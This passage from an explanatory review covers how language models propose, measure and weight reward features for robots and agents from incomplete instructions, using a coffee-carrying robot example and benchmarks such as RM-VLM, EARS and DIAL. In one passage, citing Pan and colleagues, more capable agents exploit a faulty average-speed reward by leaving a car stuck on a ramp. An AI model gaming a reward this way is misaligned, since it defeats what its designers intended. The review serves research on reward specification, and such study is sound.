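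Those percentages don't measure how often models miss what users want in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Their analysis of the failures is more useful because it shows that agents often acted without checking the calendar or the current settings, even though they could have discovered the unstated requirements by exploring the simulated phone. A robot that lists features before it looks at the desk would make the same mistake.

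### Omissions that nobody notices

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, started from omissions that people had actually made. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks, and in 176 cases they added information to a question after seeing the first answer. In 45% of these cases the original question had lacked a limit such as a period or place, in 37% a precise term, and in 33% a preference about the answer. (Some lacked more than one.)

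Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions and gave the incomplete versions to three agents. Removing limits and terms made the answers considerably worse, judged against the original question. Removing preferences had a smaller effect, which was often not statistically significant. The agents may have guessed the preferences well, or the preferences may have had little effect on the scores.

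The agents' searches relied less on words from the question and more on words found in neither the question nor the documents, which suggests they filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. They usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. They cited sources as accurately as before, so their answers still looked sound, as a reward program can when it lacks a tilt term.

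Asking a model several times may not reveal what the instruction leaves out either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had language models write ten programs for each incomplete coding task. Depending on the model and the test, all ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. A robot that drafted ten feature lists and asked the owner only when they differed would often fail to ask about an omission because all ten lists shared it.

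*AM-Bench* appears to show that agents almost totally inherit an instruction's omissions, but its result exaggerates the effect of omitting rules. When instructions left out the rules about what agents could access, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but respected the missing rules in only 4.7% of runs. However, the incomplete version of the scheduling task also tells the agent to use any "validation material that appears useful", which includes material that the full version forbids, so the agents were partly doing what they were told.

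*LHAW* deletes parts of instructions more cleanly, but it favours parts that are important and hard to guess. Of 233 incomplete office tasks, agents always failed 146 and reliably completed only 15. The deletions turned another 18 into different tasks. For example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 still makes sense without the ages, and an agent that returns all users has followed the instruction. The benchmark excludes such cases because the agent can't see that anything is missing and so has nothing to ask about. But these cases are the closest match to the coffee robot, since "Bring my coffee" is a complete task whether or not the owner cares about tilt.

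The same paper found that vague wording, such as "the file", could mislead agents more than deletion, because the agents confidently picked a file. In Masked IRL, vagueness mostly led the model to include too much. The results may differ because a mask can keep every object on the desk, while an agent has to open one file. This is a reason to have a model list features generously at first and to narrow the list using later evidence.

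### Which omissions common sense can repair

A language model's common sense is most likely to supply expectations that most people share and therefore leave unsaid. Tilt is probably one of these, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest checking the list of features again whenever the model or the prompt changes. The wording of the request probably matters too. A model may drop tilt when asked "Which of these matter for this instruction?" but include it when asked what could go wrong when a robot carries an open mug. A designer could ask both questions and combine the answers.

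An incomplete instruction can also be repaired if there are only a few ways to complete it. The model can include every object that "Stay away" might refer to in its proposed features, and a demonstration can then show which one the person meant, as long as the system hasn't already committed to a wrong guess.

Identifying a feature that matters only in an unforeseen situation requires new information about the scene. If the robot's cameras and captions identify a hearing aid, a language model will probably infer that coffee could ruin it, but the label "small object" would give the model no basis for that inference. Asking the user at that moment would help more than old demonstrations, which contain no hearing aid.

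Common sense can't supply a personal preference that the instruction doesn't hint at, such as an owner not wanting anything carried over a certain notebook. The notebook may appear on a list of objects, but a model has no basis for ranking it above the stapler. PLGA and ALGAE can look for such preferences in the owner's behaviour, and a robot can ask about them or offer a choice between motions. The robot can use this later evidence if a soft mask has kept the notebook available, but not if a hard mask has discarded it.

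Finally, a feature may be missing because the system has no way to represent it. The 19 numbers in Masked IRL include the laptop's position but not whether its lid is open, so the network can't learn "unless the lid is closed" no matter how many demonstrations it gets. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has language models discuss what different people might want, but keeps only the objectives that the environment's observations can measure. The owner can name the missing feature when asked an open question, but the robot then needs a new measurement, and sometimes a new sensor, before it can use the answer.

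### An experiment on reward features

The owners in the proposed experiment on silence could also help test whether proposed features inherit the instruction's omissions. They would first choose between pairs of motions that differ in one feature, such as B and D, which would show what each owner cares about without relying on what they say. The features should include some that nearly everyone cares about, some that are personal, like the notebook, and some that depend on an object the researcher adds later.

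Each owner would then instruct the robot in their own words. For every feature the owner cares about, the researcher would prepare two versions of the instruction that differ only in whether they mention it. Several language models would propose features from each version, once freely and once by selecting from a fixed list. The researcher would measure inheritance as the difference between the two versions in how often a model includes the feature. The researcher would also have to count irrelevant features, because a model that listed everything would appear to inherit no omissions.

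The last step would be to train rewards from the same ten demonstrations with a hard mask, a soft mask and no mask, then move the objects and plan a motion with each reward. Some demonstrations should pass near the notebook and others should have no reason to. If training with the soft mask recovers the notebook as a feature only in the first group, the robot should ask about objects its demonstrations never came near. If it fails in both groups, the penalty is too strong or ten demonstrations are too few, and varying the penalty and the number of demonstrations separately would show which.

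## How reliable model-proposed features are

Even if the owner mentions everything that matters, turning the words into a working reward takes three steps. A model has to name the right features, such as tilt. Something then has to measure each feature, such as code that reads the gripper's rotation or a vision model that processes a camera image. Finally, each feature needs a weight. The coffee can still spill if the model names tilt but the robot measures the wrong angle, or if it measures the right angle but gives it too little weight.

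Small error rates compound across steps and features. Suppose a good reward needs five features, and each of the three steps succeeds 95% of the time for each feature, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 succeed is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

The rates depend on the model, so 2023 tests of GPT-4 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The two most informative tests here used Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, and stronger models are now available.

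### Naming features that the task states

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-4-31B both to name features and to measure them, and tests the two separately. Its features are propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the drawer is open". The model writes propositions from task descriptions, then arranges them into a reward machine, which is a chart of stages. The agent moves to the next stage, and may earn reward, when a certain combination of propositions becomes true. For "pick up the red box, then the green box", the current stage records whether the agent already has the red box, which a camera image might not show.

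The experiments covered twelve tasks in a grid world, a simulated scene with a robot arm, and a 3D room with boxes and balls. In all ten runs for each environment, Gemma's propositions could express everything on the experts' list that the tasks needed, though the lists weren't identical. In the grid world, for example, Gemma could write one proposition for each of the six objects, where the experts had used three colours and two shapes. Gemma used all but one of its 173 propositions in at least one of the reward machines it then wrote. Those machines were equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed.

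Naming the features was easy here because the task descriptions stated what mattered. "Place the cube into the drawer and open the window" mentions every object involved, and the prompt limited Gemma to what the tasks refer to directly. The result shows that a fairly small model can list every stated requirement. Whether it would add an unstated feature, such as tilt for "bring my coffee", remains untested, and under that prompt it probably shouldn't.

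Dividing tasks into parts also improved the results. When Gemma received the experts' propositions and wrote a separate machine for each independent part of a task, all 120 machines were correct. When it wrote a single machine for the whole task, it failed in all ten runs on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which have several valid orders of steps.

### Measuring them from images

Gemma then judged from images whether each proposition was true. It was nearly always right in the grid world, but less consistent with the robot arm. The last column below gives the accuracy of always answering "no", calculated from how often each proposition was true.

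| Proposition | Gemma's accuracy | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |

For the window, Gemma did worse than the rule that ignores the image, even though the feature's name was right and its definition was clear. The prompt explained where the handle sits when the window is fully open and included one example image of each case. The locks were easier to judge because their handles turn red when locked. The window failure is the same kind as the missing captions on the Spot robot, where a good language model had a poor description of the scene.

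Parac and colleagues limit the damage by keeping a probability for each stage of the task instead of trusting every answer. If the agent is in stage u, the probability that it moves to stage u′ and the detector gives answer L̃ is

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ P(L | u) P(L̃ | L), over all true labels L that lead from u to u′

P(L | u) is the chance that L is true in that stage, and P(L̃ | L) comes from the detector's known error rates. In one example, an agent has to reach a red object in a grid of 64 cells, six of which hold an object. The detector reports a true proposition 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If it reports "red" but no shape, the report is probably a mistake, because every red object is a circle or a triangle. The agent therefore still assigns a 94% probability to not having reached the object. If the detector reports "red" and "circle" together, the probability that the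 agent has reached the object is 84%.

This helped a lot in some tasks. When the robot had to open both the drawer and the window, success rose from 59% to 98%, the same as with perfect labels. When it had to close and relock both, success rose from 16% to only 53%, compared with 97% for perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same imperfect labels, so the harm from imperfect labels also depends on the algorithm.

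Errors matter more in long tasks. In a grid task that required visiting six objects in a partly fixed order, Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels at random. An agent that trusted every label lost track of which stage it was in during 46% of episodes and succeeded in 55%. An agent that kept probabilities succeeded in 79%.

The probabilities are useful only if someone knows the detector's error rates, which Parac and colleagues estimated from correctly labeled recordings. They trained all their agents on the experts' propositions, so the success rates don't reflect any errors Gemma made in naming.

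Measurement is still a problem when a model judges a whole video. Liang and colleagues tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some videos showed a robot going through the right motions without any effect, putting an object in the wrong place, or undoing something it had achieved. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good ones. But scores during an attempt tracked the attempt's progress more closely than whether the robot had met the task's conditions. None of the evaluators signalled that the decisive camera view was missing. A coffee robot whose camera can't see the mug should treat the mug's tilt as unknown, but these evaluators would have given a score anyway.

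### Learning weights from imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes EARS, a system that names, measures and weights reward features without running an agent. Two instances of Gemini 3 talk to each other, one as a stakeholder who wants something done and the other as a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list objectives, drop those that the available observations can't measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest, with no preset number of features. The stakeholder also estimates each feature's range, which the system converts into a lowest and highest total over a whole run.

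EARS then generates outcomes by drawing a random total for each feature from that feature's range. For the coffee robot, one outcome might be a two-metre route with ten degrees of tilt, and another a one-metre route with thirty degrees. A labeller compares outcomes in pairs and says which is better. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. EARS fits a linear reward to the labeller's answers.

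It tries to ask only about pairs that could change the weights. If the labels are free of noise, EARS considers every set of weights that agrees with the labels so far and finds the smallest and largest values, ℓ and u, that they give for the difference in score, w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂). Here Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the feature totals of the two outcomes. The pair's value is

f(Φ₁, Φ₂) = u − ℓ if ℓ and u have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

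Suppose the labels have fixed the weight on length at −1 and narrowed the weight on tilt to between −1 and 0. One route is a metre longer than another but has two units less tilt. The longer route's score minus the shorter route's is between −1 and +1, so a label for which route is better would rule out some of the remaining weights. If the longer route had only 0.4 units less tilt, the difference would be between −1 and −0.6. Every remaining reward would then score the shorter route higher, so the label would give EARS no new information.

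### Three tasks with a history

The researchers took their tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studied slightly wrong rewards. In one example, a self-driving car has to merge onto a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks let the car merge. Agents with larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars on the motorway. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time. In the paper's experiments, more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

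EARS had to match two different rewards in each of three tasks. In the pandemic task, an agent sets the level of lockdown rules. Both rewards penalise critical cases, strict rules and rule changes, and one adds a political penalty for tightening the rules while infections are very low. In the glucose task, an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. One reward is based on health risk and the other on financial cost. In the traffic task, one reward combines speed, safe distances and smooth driving, and the other is average speed.

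The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation on 500 recorded runs to measure how well a learned reward matched the true one. This correlation is the share of pairs of runs that the two rewards rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 is about what chance would give, and −1 is a complete reversal. With motions A, B and C from the mug example, a reward without tilt gets only the order of A and B wrong, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A reward without tilt or the laptop gets all three pairs wrong and scores −1.

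### Direct prompting and EARS

The alternative to EARS was to have Gemini 3 write the whole reward in a single attempt, as many earlier systems do before revising. Both methods used either a realistic description or a detailed one. The realistic description resembled what a careful person might write. A model wrote the detailed description by reading the true reward's code and describing it, including the trade-offs. In the EARS columns below, Gemini also labelled the pairs, guided by the same description.

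| True reward | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, financial cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed, distance and comfort | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

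EARS usually did better, with its largest lead on the health-risk reward. It did poorly on the combined traffic reward. On the pandemic reward with political cost, it reached only 0.32 with the detailed description, though that still beat direct prompting.

More detailed descriptions of the objective didn't reliably help direct prompting. On the health-risk reward, it scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. The detailed descriptions give the correct trade-offs between features but omit some details needed to measure them. The traffic description includes a "minimum safe threshold" for the gap between cars, but not its value of one second. In the pandemic description, the political cost applies when infections are "negligible or very low", while the code sets the limit at half a percent of the population. Average speed has no hidden threshold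 or curve, and direct prompting matched it perfectly. So at least part of the trouble is probably in measuring the features, even when the description gives the model the right names and trade-offs.

With 2,000 noisy labels based on the true reward, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose rewards, 0.90 on average speed, and 0.94 on the pandemic reward without political cost. On the pandemic reward with political cost, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.32 using Gemini's labels. EARS can evidently propose features that express most of that reward. Much of the loss with Gemini's labels therefore probably came from errors in judging which outcomes were better, which are errors in weighting.

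These figures are somewhat too favourable to EARS, though. The true reward scores real runs, but EARS needs labels for imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute labeller that could score them. They fitted it to reproduce the true ranking of the evaluation runs as well as the proposed features allowed, then graded EARS on those same runs. If the features lacked something important, the substitute could rely on other features that happened to correlate with it in those runs. The results with Gemini's labels don't have this weakness.

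No person labelled any of the pairs. Real owners might struggle to label them, because EARS draws each total independently and can produce physically impossible outcomes, such as a half-metre route that takes ten minutes to pass over the laptop. The researchers call this an open question and suggest a study with experts in each field.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

A rank correlation of 0.9 means that the reward puts 95% of the pairs in the right order, if there are no ties. A high correlation does not guarantee that a robot trained on the reward will succeed. By the same calculation, the rewards that Tien and colleagues learned had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 on new pairs, but one of the robots trained on them almost never succeeded.

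The correlation averages over recorded behaviour, but a robot searches for the behaviour with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. If tilt decides the order of only one pair in twenty, a reward without tilt can still score 0.9, and the robot can still choose the motion that tips the mug. The runs used to grade EARS came from agents training on the true reward, so none of them was being trained to maximise the learned one. The researchers trained no agents on the learned rewards because training in these environments is resource-intensive.

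*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) explains why a learned reward should be tested by training a new agent on it from scratch. Many systems train an agent and a reward together. Even if that agent behaves well, a new one trained on the finished reward can fail. The paper argues that a method that fails this test has learned a way of behaving rather than a reward function.

A perfect match also reproduces any flaws in the reward it matches. Direct prompting scored 1.00 on average speed, the reward that led Pan and colleagues' larger agents to leave a car stuck on the ramp.

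### Extra features and missing ones

A model unsure whether a feature matters may wrongly include it or wrongly leave it out, and the two mistakes have different consequences. Suppose the model lists length, tilt and motor noise for the coffee robot, but the owner doesn't care about noise. In the recordings, each unit of tilt comes with one unit of noise because the same motor turns the wrist. The data then determine only the sum of the weights on tilt and noise, −0.5. If the fitted reward assigns the whole −0.5 to noise, a robot with a quieter motor will tip the mug freely.

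The remedy is to show the owner pairs of motions with the same length and tilt but different amounts of noise. The owner will pick each about half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the motions in each pair differ by d units of noise, the standard error of the noise weight after n choices is about

2 / (d√n)

With d = 1, this is 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.1 after 400. With d = 4, it is 0.05 after 100. An extra feature therefore requires some additional data, but its weight shrinks towards zero as the choices accumulate.

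Suppose the feature list includes route length but not mug tilt. The owner chooses between route A, which is shorter but tips the mug, and route B, which is 0.4 metres longer but keeps it level, and picks B 83% of the time. A learner using only length can match this rate only with a weight of +4 per metre, since 4 × 0.4 gives the true reward difference of 1.6. A thousand more choices between A and B would only make the learner more confident, wrongly, that the owner prefers longer routes.

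Choices between B and D, which differ only in tilt, would at least show that a feature is missing. The owner would pick B about 88% of the time, while every reward built from the listed features predicts 50%. Reweighting those features can't change that prediction, so someone has to name tilt as a feature.

When it is unclear whether a feature matters, it is usually better to include it. Models include some irrelevant features and leave out some relevant ones, and GPT-4o did both when it wrote masks for the vague commands in Hwang and colleagues' paper.

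Including every variable isn't a solution either. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* also tested EARS with the environment's raw observations instead of the features Gemini had written. With the same number of labels, the scores on the two glucose rewards fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The researchers think this happened because EARS kept selecting pairs that differed in irrelevant variables, where its uncertainty was high but labels provided no useful information. This isn't a clean test of extra features, because the raw list also lacks some that matter. For example, a weighted sum of raw blood-sugar readings can't penalise both high and low sugar. That requires a feature that measures the distance from a healthy level.

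### Letting the model propose and the data discard

A model can propose a long list of features freely, and a sparse regression can then remove those that don't help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide when a language-model agent should use extra computation to compare possible actions. Its system, DIAL, learns a yes-or-no rule instead of a reward, but the problem of selecting features is much the same.

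DIAL first collects data over 50 episodes. At each step, it flips a coin to decide whether to use extra computation. When it does, it starts from the same state to try both the agent's ordinary action and the one chosen with extra computation, and records which turned out better. The choice is random because an agent that used extra computation only when uncertain could never discover that uncertainty is a poor guide to when extra computation helps.

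A language model then reads a summary of the data and writes code for five features. These join a few general ones, such as the number of steps taken, and the system fits weights w and a constant b by minimising

Σ loss(w·φ + b, U) + (1/C) Σ |wᵢ|

Here U is 1 if the extra computation helped and 0 if it didn't. The second term is the lasso penalty, which removes features that don't improve the fit enough, and C controls its strength.

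Across six environments, the regression kept 14 of the 30 features the model proposed. It kept four in an online shopping task, including whether the page mentioned a price, and none in a crafting game. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the proposed features raised the success rate on a fact-checking task from 40.7% to 49.8%. In the other five environments, they changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

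Li and colleagues also fitted about 30 candidate features with and without the penalty. In the shopping task, average success was 42.7% with the penalty and 36.2% without it, but results varied by about seven points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. In two other environments, the penalty made almost no difference. A penalty that shrinks weights without setting any to zero did about as well. The evidence that pruning produces a list short enough to read is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

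Pruning can also turn a harmless extra feature into a missing one. If the laptop was out of the arm's reach in every recording, a regression will discard the laptop feature as useless. It would be safer to discard a feature only if it varied in the data and still made no difference.

DIAL's results also show why a model shouldn't guess the sign of a weight. On the fact-checking task, greater uncertainty was correlated with less benefit from extra computation when the agent was Phi-3.5-mini (−0.16), but with more benefit when it was Llama-3.1-8B (+0.43). When Li and colleagues reversed the signs of all the learned weights but kept the same features, success in a question-answering task fell from 95.2% to 58.2%.

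### Agreement between runs, models and people

If a model writes a very different reward each time, a good result from one attempt is weak evidence that the next will be good. Each EARS score is an average of three complete runs. On the health-risk reward with the realistic description, direct prompting had a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.10 for EARS. Individual direct-prompting runs therefore typically differed from their average by about 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemma's propositions were much more stable over ten runs, probably because the task descriptions left little to guess.

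Runs can also agree because they all miss the same thing, as when ten programs for an incomplete coding task all behave identically. EARS is particularly prone to this because Gemini plays both the stakeholder and the facilitator, and in the more practical version it also labels the pairs. If Gemini leaves out tilt, no later step is likely to add it.

A second model might help, but adding one creates other problems. Two models can measure a feature of the same name differently, as GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 apparently did with readability in Go and colleagues' tests. Named preference dimensions can also reflect the biases of the model that proposed them.

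Agreement with users is the least studied aspect of reliability. *RM-VLM* judged model-proposed features against a list written by experts, and EARS judged them against a formula, so neither shows how often a model's list includes what a particular user cares about.

### A test of all three steps

The owners in the experiments proposed earlier could supply that standard, because their choices between motions would show which features matter to each of them. Several current models would each propose features twenty times from the same instructions. If a model lists tilt in 15 of its 20 runs, a merged list from a few runs will nearly always include it. If no model ever lists tilt, more runs won't help, and the robot has to learn it from the owner.

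The researchers would check the measurements against instruments, such as an angle sensor fixed to the mug, on motions the models had not been given. They would then fit the weights to some of each owner's choices and test them on the rest.

Researchers could find out which step does the most harm by replacing one step at a time with a correct version, as Parac and colleagues did when they swapped Gemma's labels for perfect ones. One reward would use the owner's true list of features, another would use the sensor's readings, and a third would use weights fitted to many more choices. For example, if the sensor's readings improve the robot's behaviour far more than the true list does, better cameras and code will help more than better prompts.

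Researchers should then use each finished reward to train a robot from scratch in rooms where the laptop and chair are in new places, and the owners should judge the motions it learns. If the owners reject those motions even though the reward ranked the recorded ones almost perfectly, the reward has a flaw that the recordings didn't reveal. The researchers could then compare the rejected motions with ones the owners like to see whether a feature was missing, badly measured or wrongly weighted.
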